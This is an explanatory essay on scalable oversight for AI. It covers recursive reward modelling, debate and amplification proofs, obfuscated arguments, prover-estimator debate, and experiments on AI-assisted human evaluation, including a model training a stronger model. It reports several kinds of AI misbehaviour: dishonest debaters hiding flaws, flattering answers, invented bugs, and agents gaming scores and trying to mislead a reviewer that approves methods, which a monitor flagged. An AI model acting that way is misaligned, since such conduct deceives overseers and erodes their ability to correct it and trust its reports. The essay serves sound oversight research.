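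Hubinger's proof for recursive reward modelling uses a very simple version of the scheme. Each episode has one step, in which the agent receives a question s and gives an answer a. The reward model copies the assisted human's scores exactly. The human first works out an answer with the model's help, written H(s, M), and then scores the agent's answer as

−d(a, H(s, M)),

where d is the distance between the two answers. (Hubinger's published formula leaves out the minus sign, without which the agent would earn most for the answer furthest from the human's.) As with approval ratings based only on closeness, the agent gets the highest score by copying the human's answer, so an optimal model satisfies M(s) = H(s, M) for every question. This version of recursive reward modelling can therefore do at least whatever imitative amplification can.

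It remains to show that a person who consults M can answer very hard questions. To do so, Hubinger has the person simulate a computer. For any problem in PSPACE, some program solves it with limited memory. The person receives a snapshot of that program's memory. If the program has finished, the person reports its result. Otherwise, the person works out one step and passes the new snapshot to M. An optimal M must therefore be right about every snapshot in which the program has finished, then about snapshots one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

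A snapshot has to fit into a question, which limits this strategy to PSPACE. Hubinger later avoided this limit by using smaller questions, roughly of the form "What is in memory cell j after step i?" The answer depends on only a few cells after step i − 1, so the person needs only a few subquestions. The questions stay short even for very long programs. A program with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would run for about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, but each step number has at most 31 digits.

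Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling all access EXP in this way. If people can also pass on pointers to texts that are too long to read, imitative amplification accesses every decidable problem. These are lower bounds, so the schemes may also access harder problems.

### What the proof leaves out

Recursive reward modelling is hard to analyse mainly because nobody knows in general what a single step of reward modelling converges to. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the reward model copies the human perfectly. It also assumes single-step episodes, which remove the long-term planning that distinguishes reward modelling from approval-based amplification.

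In the proof, the human always works out an answer first, then scores the agent's answer by how close it is to their own. This leaves out the main argument for recursive reward modelling, which was that people can judge work they could not produce. An agent trained this way can at best learn to give the assisted human's answers faster. Real evaluators might not even judge closeness accurately, because reading the agent's answer can bias their ratings.

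A scheme can access a complexity class as long as a good strategy for the evaluators exists, even if they wouldn't follow it and nobody knows what it is. A person who gives the highest score to the most flattering answer also counts as a polynomial-time evaluator, and the optimal model for that person is a flatterer. One reader of the proofs pointed out that a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, yet mathematicians took more than 350 years to find such a proof.

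The strategy in the proof also conflicts with Hubinger's own argument that HCH is safe. Everyone in the proof carries out a program one small step at a time, but the safety argument assumes that people are instructed not to do this. The result about power and the safety argument therefore apply to people with different instructions. The proof does not address how much a tree can do when its people follow the safety argument's instruction.

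Polynomial time only loosely describes human ability. Rohin Shah said that he could solve small instances of very hard logic problems but could not multiply a trillion numbers, even though that task is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, so they don't capture the fixed limits on what a person can do.

Human judgement also can't be inspected like a program, and this matters for some of the mathematics. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any PSPACE question by conversing with it. But Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, notes that the theorem no longer holds when the checker relies on human judgements as a *black box*, which it can consult but not look inside. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that one powerful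 AI system could convince a person in the same way.

### Optimal models that nobody can train

A forum reader used Hubinger's results to object to the case for safety. We can't build machines that solve problems outside P, at least not at a useful scale. Optimal models under these schemes would solve such problems, so we can't build them. The existing arguments for safety are about optimal models, so they don't show that the models we can train would be safe.

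Shah replied that the objection takes an analogy literally. The polynomial-time program stands for a human, so the first premise means that we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't solve, which is much less plausible. Shah agreed that trained models would not be optimal, but still thought the results were worth having. He has more faith in a reinforcement learning algorithm if someone has proved that it converges under ideal conditions, even if those conditions never hold in practice. He was less impressed by the method of proof, because he didn't expect any of the schemes to work by simulating a computer.

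Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models may not apply to real ones. He said this did not necessarily count against a scheme, but that it meant finding guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal.

Shah answers the literal objection, but Hubinger concedes most of what matters for safety. The proofs show that the schemes could in principle draw on far more ability than the human has. They provide no reason to think that a model slightly short of the optimum is only slightly less trustworthy, and a higher complexity class makes the optimum harder to approach.

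### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters showed the gap between optimal and real systems. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate on physics questions. They had fixed several problems with the rules, such as evasive debaters and ambiguous wording, but had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where the mistake was.

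Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows it isn't prime, but nobody has publicly found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers up to that point into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debaters keep splitting until there are a million ranges, a judge who checks one at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw.

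The same trick works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, and after 20 rounds there are about a million assertions, only one of which is false.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA argument to fool anyone, because it looks so different from an honest proof. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees something complicated, and the step that the judge checks is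 correct.

The theoretical guarantees are much weaker when the debaters have limited computing power. With perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, or in an even larger class if the judge can also use answers from cross-examination. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano say that the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may make random choices. In practice, the judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

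Barnes said that iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like one with a good split and a correct answer unless somebody expands the whole tree. Recursive reward modelling seems equally vulnerable to this problem. If A2 supports a transit plan with a thousand plausible claims, A1 may have good reason to think that one is wrong, for example because such plans usually run over budget, but be unable to identify which one. In the rail joint problem, the agent had information about the flaw that the evaluator lacked. Here A2 can't locate the flaw either, so more honesty from A2 wouldn't help.

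### Debate with probabilities

Debaters could avoid obfuscated arguments by writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could check is short. Recursion is attractive because the debaters only have to write out the part they disagree about.

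Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require the critic to find the mistake. One system, the *prover*, whom they call Alice, answers a question and splits the argument for her answer into subclaims. The other, the *estimator* or Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. A round works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's existing probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
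2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol works out what these imply about the claim. If Bob had given it 90% and the new figures imply 60%, Alice gains 0.3 if she had said "too high" and loses 0.3 if she had said "too low".
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

A human judges the last round directly. Gains and losses are larger in later rounds, so if Alice is honest and eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency, she recovers whatever she lost earlier.

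Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false. Bob can say that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true, but together his estimates imply that the argument is certainly wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice picks to challenge his estimate, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is only 0.1 too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob therefore doesn't need to find the false subclaim to stop Alice from gaining much by attacking his estimates.

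Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice whose ten subclaims are all true. His small errors about the subclaims would add up to a completely wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be correct has ρ = 100.

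Their main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob by being honest, where d is the depth of the debate. However Alice argues, some Bob with limited extra computing power can hold her expected reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so when Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol errs on the side of safety by rejecting true arguments along with false ones.

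It follows that if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that both strategies are close enough to optimal. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and later joined as authors.

This is a real advance on results about all-powerful models, since the guarantee covers systems with limited computing power and doesn't require Alice to be exactly optimal. The conditions are still strict. Take ten subclaims per round, a depth of five, ρ = 4 and a target of 95% correct answers, so that ε = 0.01. Then ρ^(d+1) is 4,096, and Alice may lack the answers, or lack a stable argument, on only about two questions in a million each. The bound on the size of Bob's computation is proportional to

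q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims, n the length of the question, and η = ε/ρ^(d+1) the error allowed in Alice's reward. With these numbers, and ignoring the constant, it comes to more than 10²² operations for each symbol in the question. A real Bob might need far less, but "comparable" effort here describes how Bob's effort grows with the question and with Alice's own effort, and the constant can be enormous.

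The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice, so ordinary training would have to find an equally good Bob another way.

### Does the guarantee cover recursive reward modelling?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list amplification among the schemes that suffer from obfuscated arguments, and hope that future work will combine their ideas with other protocols. Their theorem doesn't apply to recursive reward modelling as it stands, mainly because it requires an opponent with at least as many resources as the system being opposed. In their protocol the opponent, Bob, responds to a fixed Alice and has somewhat more computing power than she does. In recursive reward modelling, however, A(k−1) is supposed to have a simpler task than A(k), and in the basic version A(k−1)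 finishes training before A(k) starts.

The rewards also differ. Alice's reward comes from consistency checks on Bob's numbers and a human judgement at the end, whereas A(k) learns from a reward model, which has the errors described earlier. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no questions where both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that could in principle be checked with human help, so it doesn't cover tasks like writing a fantasy novel.

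Developers could change the scheme to fit the theorem by training the assistant as an estimator alongside the agent it judges, and having the user settle only the last subclaim. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* already allows all the agents to be copies of one agent that play different parts in an adversarial game. The theorem would then apply wherever its conditions held, but the changed scheme would be debate. The change might be worthwhile for a plan that rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is harder to see where a stable argument would come from when the quality of the work depends on the whole, as with a novel or a piece of software with one critical security check.

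These results all assume that the final human judgements are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that further work is needed on systematic human error and on the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) develops the second point. Theorems about debate concern whether it reaches the right verdict. But a system can argue honestly and within the rules while the transcript discloses information that it shouldn't, so a correct verdict is not enough for the outer alignment that developers want.

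### What it costs to agree on many objectives

Most of these theorems concern what a scheme could achieve. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, Nayebi tries to prove limits that hold for any scheme. The model has N participants, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which assigns every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The participants start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, for every objective, their expected values end up within ε of one another with high probability.

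Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however clever the participants are. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people should agree on a short list instead.

However, the amount of communication the formula requires is prohibitive only if the number of objectives or participants is astronomical, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. With a thousand objectives, ten participants and ε = 0.01, it is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, leaving out constants. With one user, one agent and one objective, as in the original proposal for recursive reward modelling, it is about 27 bits. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, so the result sets a minimum amount of communication and doesn't make alignment impossible. In the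 example with a thousand objectives, the upper limit guaranteed for that method is at least 10²⁴ messages if the chance of failure is to stay below 1%, so the amount actually needed could be almost anywhere between the two bounds.

A stronger bound also grows with D, the number of possible situations, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred independent yes-or-no features. It holds only for methods where each bit of a message shifts beliefs by a limited factor and where the participants first construct a shared starting belief in one particular way. It also assumes that the participants begin some distance apart and that their initial knowledge has a special structure.

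Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" when there are many situations and limited samples. For participants with limited computing power, this conclusion rests on a proof about two participants who differ only about a rare situation. With the kind of sampling Nayebi considers, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs are. If ν is one in a million, they need about a million samples. If ν shrinks exponentially as the number of situations grows, no realistic number of samples is enough.

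This is sound as a claim about what samples can miss, but reward hacking also requires an agent that seeks out the missed situation and makes it common. The model contains no such agent, and without one, a disagreement about an extremely rare case does little harm on average. In the earlier example of the odd outputs, training did make a rare case common, raising the odd outputs from one in a thousand to nearly all. Whether hacking is inevitable therefore depends on how far training moves the agent away from the sampled cases, which a penalty or a round of retraining can change.

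Agreement is also a weaker goal than alignment. In Nayebi's model, the participants succeed whether the AI comes to share the human's estimates or persuades the human to share its own. Ignoring this difference is a serious omission for recursive reward modelling, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more of the trained models' answers even though the answers were barely more accurate.

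Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, for example by searching for them adversarially, instead of covering everything evenly. This avoids the worst of the bounds by making D smaller. However, somebody has to identify the dangerous situations beforehand, including those that become common only once a more capable agent starts looking for them.

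## What have experiments with assisted evaluation shown?

The theorems assume that the person's final judgement is right. Experiments can test whether help from a model makes people's judgements more accurate. A more direct test of the objective is to train a new model on the assisted judgements and measure the result by a standard that the judges didn't have, but few studies have done this.

### From toy problems to whole books

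Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five puzzles in 2018. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 64 shuffles. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the human's place and split each question into easier ones. For example, the question of where an item goes after 32 shuffles can be split into where it goes after 16 and where it goes from there after 16 more.

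The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. The experiment shows that training can stay stable even when the target depends on the model's own earlier answers. It is much less informative about the objective, because the program always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues said it gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

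Wu and colleagues (2021) used human evaluators in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The evaluators compared each higher-level summary with the summaries it was based on and didn't read the book, so they relied on the model's earlier work. The model then learned from their judgements by reward modelling.

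Other people, who had read the books, rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% got a six, which was typical of summaries written by people, and about 15% got a five. Much of the shortfall probably came from the model's weakness, but the objective also had a gap. If the summary of chapter two leaves out a key dropped under a bench, and the key solves the murder in chapter thirty, nobody judging the top-level summary can see that anything is missing.

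### Critics that find flaws and invent them

Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. However, the models were often better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at explaining what was wrong with the bad one. Their critiques seemed to leave out information that the models used to judge the answers.

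OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review code. For its training, contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. McAleese and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than paid reviewers.

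CriticGPT also invented bugs, and an evaluator who believes one is real will mark down correct code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the human filtering was useful. Neither study trained a new model on the assisted judgements. Such a model might have learned to write better code, or to write code whose bugs the critic was less likely to notice.

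### When people judge an answer they expect to be right

An assistant can also make evaluators too trusting. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions, each with two possible answers, covered medicine, two areas of law, and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

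In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with an older OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model was right on three of each person's four questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

The model was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. That alone would have raised accuracy from 75% to about 84%, so participants must have lost about 13 percentage points by rejecting correct answers. Twenty of the 72 successes were luck, because the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from information it gave them. A model that had consistent but false beliefs, or was good at deception,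 would be harder to catch this way.

Half the participants first read an argument for each answer, both written by the model, which resembles a single round of debate. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

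The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers, all with supporting arguments by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

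Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This still happened among participants who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be correct.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to answer the same questions by web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. These participants averaged 73%, so judging an answer was no easier than finding one. This was despite the people who saw GPT-4's answers also having an explanation, which Leike and colleagues had hoped would make yes-or-no answers easier to judge. The web-search group was small and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit.

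An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had produced more encouraging results, with people who consulted a model doing better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at judging an argument.

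The researchers also tried to pass the assisted person's skill on to a model, in a crude version of imitative amplification. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning. GPT-3.5 scored 75% on the 72 test questions without this help and 84.9% with the best imitation, though some of that gain was probably luck because there were 192 participants to choose from. They later trained a newer model on 72 records of online research by the two best participants, but it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

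A reward model trained on the judgments of evaluators like these would mostly learn to reward agreement with the assistant. Nobody had trained the assistant to be persuasive, and evaluators might do worse against an agent trained to win their approval, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. But the models date from 2023, and current ones can probably write more useful research guidance.

### Is criticism easier than the task?

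The recursion would be more promising if each level of criticism were easier than the one below. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with people and models. One participant answered a question, another criticised the answer, a third criticised that criticism, and so on. The researchers found encouraging evidence that judging a critique can be easier than writing one, and that the pattern continues at higher levels.

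This setup is closer to recursive reward modelling than a single round of help is, but the questions had known answers and the critics were trying to be useful. Someone judging a critique can check whether the flaw it names is real, but to judge the original work they also have to know whether the critic missed anything worse. Higher-level judges also have more to read than the people below them, so part of any improvement may come from additional attempts at the same question.

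Finding faults can also be harder than doing the task. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, gave language models subtly faulty programs and asked for an input that would make each one fail. One of the best models at the time succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although it could probably have solved up to 48% of the same problems from scratch. The test is demanding because it requires production as well as evaluation, and a model might recognise that a program is wrong but be unable to construct an input that makes it fail. But an evaluator often needs this kind of evidence, because merely saying that something is wrong doesn't help when the agent denies it.

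Judging is clearly easier when an expert only has to rule something out. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's disease but certain that it isn't a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the option in their own field is correct. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the system also avoided that option. With K options, the estimate of the system's accuracy is

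(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. These judgements contain less information than full answers, so at this accuracy it takes almost four times as many to get an equally precise estimate.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a signal for improving AI systems, which worked without any expert who could solve the whole problem. This supports dividing the evaluation in recursive reward modelling among people or assistants with narrow knowledge. But the estimate depends on a complete list of options and on specialists who don't make mistakes about their own options. A transit plan has no complete list of alternatives, and its flaws may fall between two specialists' fields.

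### Helping people to say what they want

AI can assist people before there is any output to evaluate. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask an AI system to build a website but can't specify every requirement. Their system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". After each part, the system revises the remaining questions based on the answers, and at the end it writes a full specification.

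To measure success, the researchers wrote detailed specifications from real websites and treated each one as what some user wanted. A language model played the user, with the full specification in its instructions, and another model counted how many of the requirements appeared in the final document. Across 37 projects, the shares were:

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
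|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that Gemini did 54% better with the tree than with ordinary conversation. But conversation had made Gemini's result worse than asking nothing, and the tree's improvement over the coding agent was 19%. For Claude it was only about two percentage points. A real user who tried the system on ten projects also got better documents as the questions continued.

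This is one of the few recent studies that measure whether the result matches someone's intentions rather than whether an answer is correct. But the simulated user had a complete and consistent set of wishes and only had to reveal them. Real users form many of their preferences when they see the options, and the way the system presents those options can influence what they prefer. Zhou and colleagues warn that the process may build on an early misunderstanding and settle on a wrong objective.

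They also trained the question-asking model by reinforcement learning. In one version, its only reward came from the user, and it lost points whenever the user replied "don't care". This raised the share of satisfied requirements from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the hidden specification raised the share to 55.9%, but nobody has that specification outside an experiment.

The user's signal rewards the model for avoiding questions that bore the user. For example, someone who wants a recipe-sharing site may not care about backups until the recipes are lost, so a model trained on this reward would learn not to ask how often to make them. On the parts of the document that training hadn't covered, the user-only reward lowered the average slightly in one test set-up and raised it slightly in another.

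Commercial systems now ask some questions of this kind. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the model asks for missing information when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep working on other parts while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a decision on consequential matters.

### Judging research proposals

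Developers might need assisted evaluation for AI safety research, since the value of a project may not be clear for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for such research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from one to five. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

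Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a researcher from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

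Models had to predict the preferred proposal in each pair. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time when it used the most computation and 48% when it used little. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general practical tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs.

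Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Given its overall score, this implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Models scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs when the researchers hid the question. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Because of these biases, the scores could understate what the models understand.

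Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in this test but, like almost every other model, was close to chance at comparing them. Models may produce research ideas more easily than they can judge them, or researchers' opinions may be a poor guide to which proposals are good. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources for a considered opinion. Either explanation is a problem for reward modelling. The first would make models weak assistants for this kind of judgement, and the second would mean that the reward model learns from labels on which competent people barely agree.

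### A model that trains a stronger model

The experiment closest to real recursion is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index and the early Opus scored 158, so the weaker model was training a slightly stronger one.

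Over about 60 hours, Sonnet wrote more than 50 sets of training examples, trained the early Opus on each and looked at the results. The best set produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That set contained about 2,400 examples, whereas published methods for other models have used between 300,000 and over a million human or AI preferences. Some of those methods started from models with no alignment training, so the comparison probably overstates the reduction in data.

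Sonnet could choose only the training data, and the researchers decided what counted as success. They chose ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and seeking power, and measured them with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations and grades its behaviour. They also rejected any set of examples that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it better at noticing that it was being tested.

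In this experiment, the earlier model searched for a way to raise a score that the researchers had already defined. In recursive reward modelling, it would instead have helped people decide whether its successor's behaviour was good. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that one model can do much of the work of training another, but it provides little evidence about whether assisted human judgement is a good objective. The 65% is also the best of many attempts on the measure Sonnet was trying to improve, so some of it may be due to luck or overfitting to the test.

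Chen and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that the work is comparatively safe to automate because tests fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. This avoids the problem that recursive reward modelling is meant to solve. They say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the automated researcher cannot work on a failure for which nobody has written a test.

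In their main experiments, teams of agents running Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce one kind of failure at a time in small open models. For all ten failures, the best methods also did better than no training on a test the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over. This supports Leike and colleagues' advice to divide an evaluation so that it covers every aspect of the outcome.

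For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, but the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent imitated the format of a test in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any cheating that neither the agents nor a copy of the same model would recognise.

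### What laboratories use in production

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* similarly describes scalable oversight as a subject discussed mostly in theory. Whether Bodkin and colleagues are right depends on how much of a protocol a laboratory has to use for it to count.

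Laboratories have long used models to judge other models' outputs. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), people write a list of principles and a model decides which of two answers follows them better. A reward model learns from those decisions. Anthropic has used this method to train Claude. OpenAI has said that since GPT-4 it has used *rule-based rewards*, which divide good behaviour into simple statements such as "the answer contains an apology". A model judges whether each statement is true, and a formula turns the judgements into a reward. According to a 2025 report by Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, its model Kimi K2 graded its own open-ended answers. Moonshot AI used tasks with checkable results to keep that grading up to date.

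Like recursive reward modelling, these methods use a model's judgement in the training objective, and rule-based rewards also divide the evaluation into easier questions. But in these methods a person sets the standard once and the model makes the individual judgements, whereas in recursive reward modelling a person makes each judgement with the model's help. They can still fail in the ways described earlier, since an agent may exploit a model that grades it as readily as it would exploit one that imitates a person's grades. These methods provide no evidence on whether assistance lets people judge work that they couldn't judge alone.

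OpenAI came closest to the full idea with CriticGPT. When it announced the model in June 2024, it said it was beginning to build similar critics into the process its trainers use to rate answers, which would amount to one level of recursive reward modelling. OpenAI was describing a plan, and it did not report how the resulting models differed.

More recently, Zeeb (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a blog post for the software company Vellum, that Astra was the first OpenAI release for which earlier OpenAI models supervised the training. This could mean that the earlier models graded answers, helped people grade them, or watched for technical faults during the run. Only helping people grade answers would be assisted evaluation in the sense of the 2018 proposals. A company blog post about another company's model is also weak evidence for any of the three.

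So Bodkin and colleagues' claim holds for the complete schemes, in which people and models judge together over several levels. It would be misleading as a description of who judges the outputs, because models already do much of the judging.

Assisted evaluation is also spreading without any protocol, because of the volume of AI output more than its difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume will overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand the content. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. An OpenAI researcher who writes as "roon" said that staff now had "really no choice but to ask another astra to read" what Astra had produced.

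A researcher who approves work because of such a reading is an assisted evaluator. The AI reader and the AI author are then copies of the same model, as they were in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, and the researcher has the same reason to expect the work to be right. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for selected pieces of work to explain them without AI help, and that development of a piece stop if nobody can explain it.
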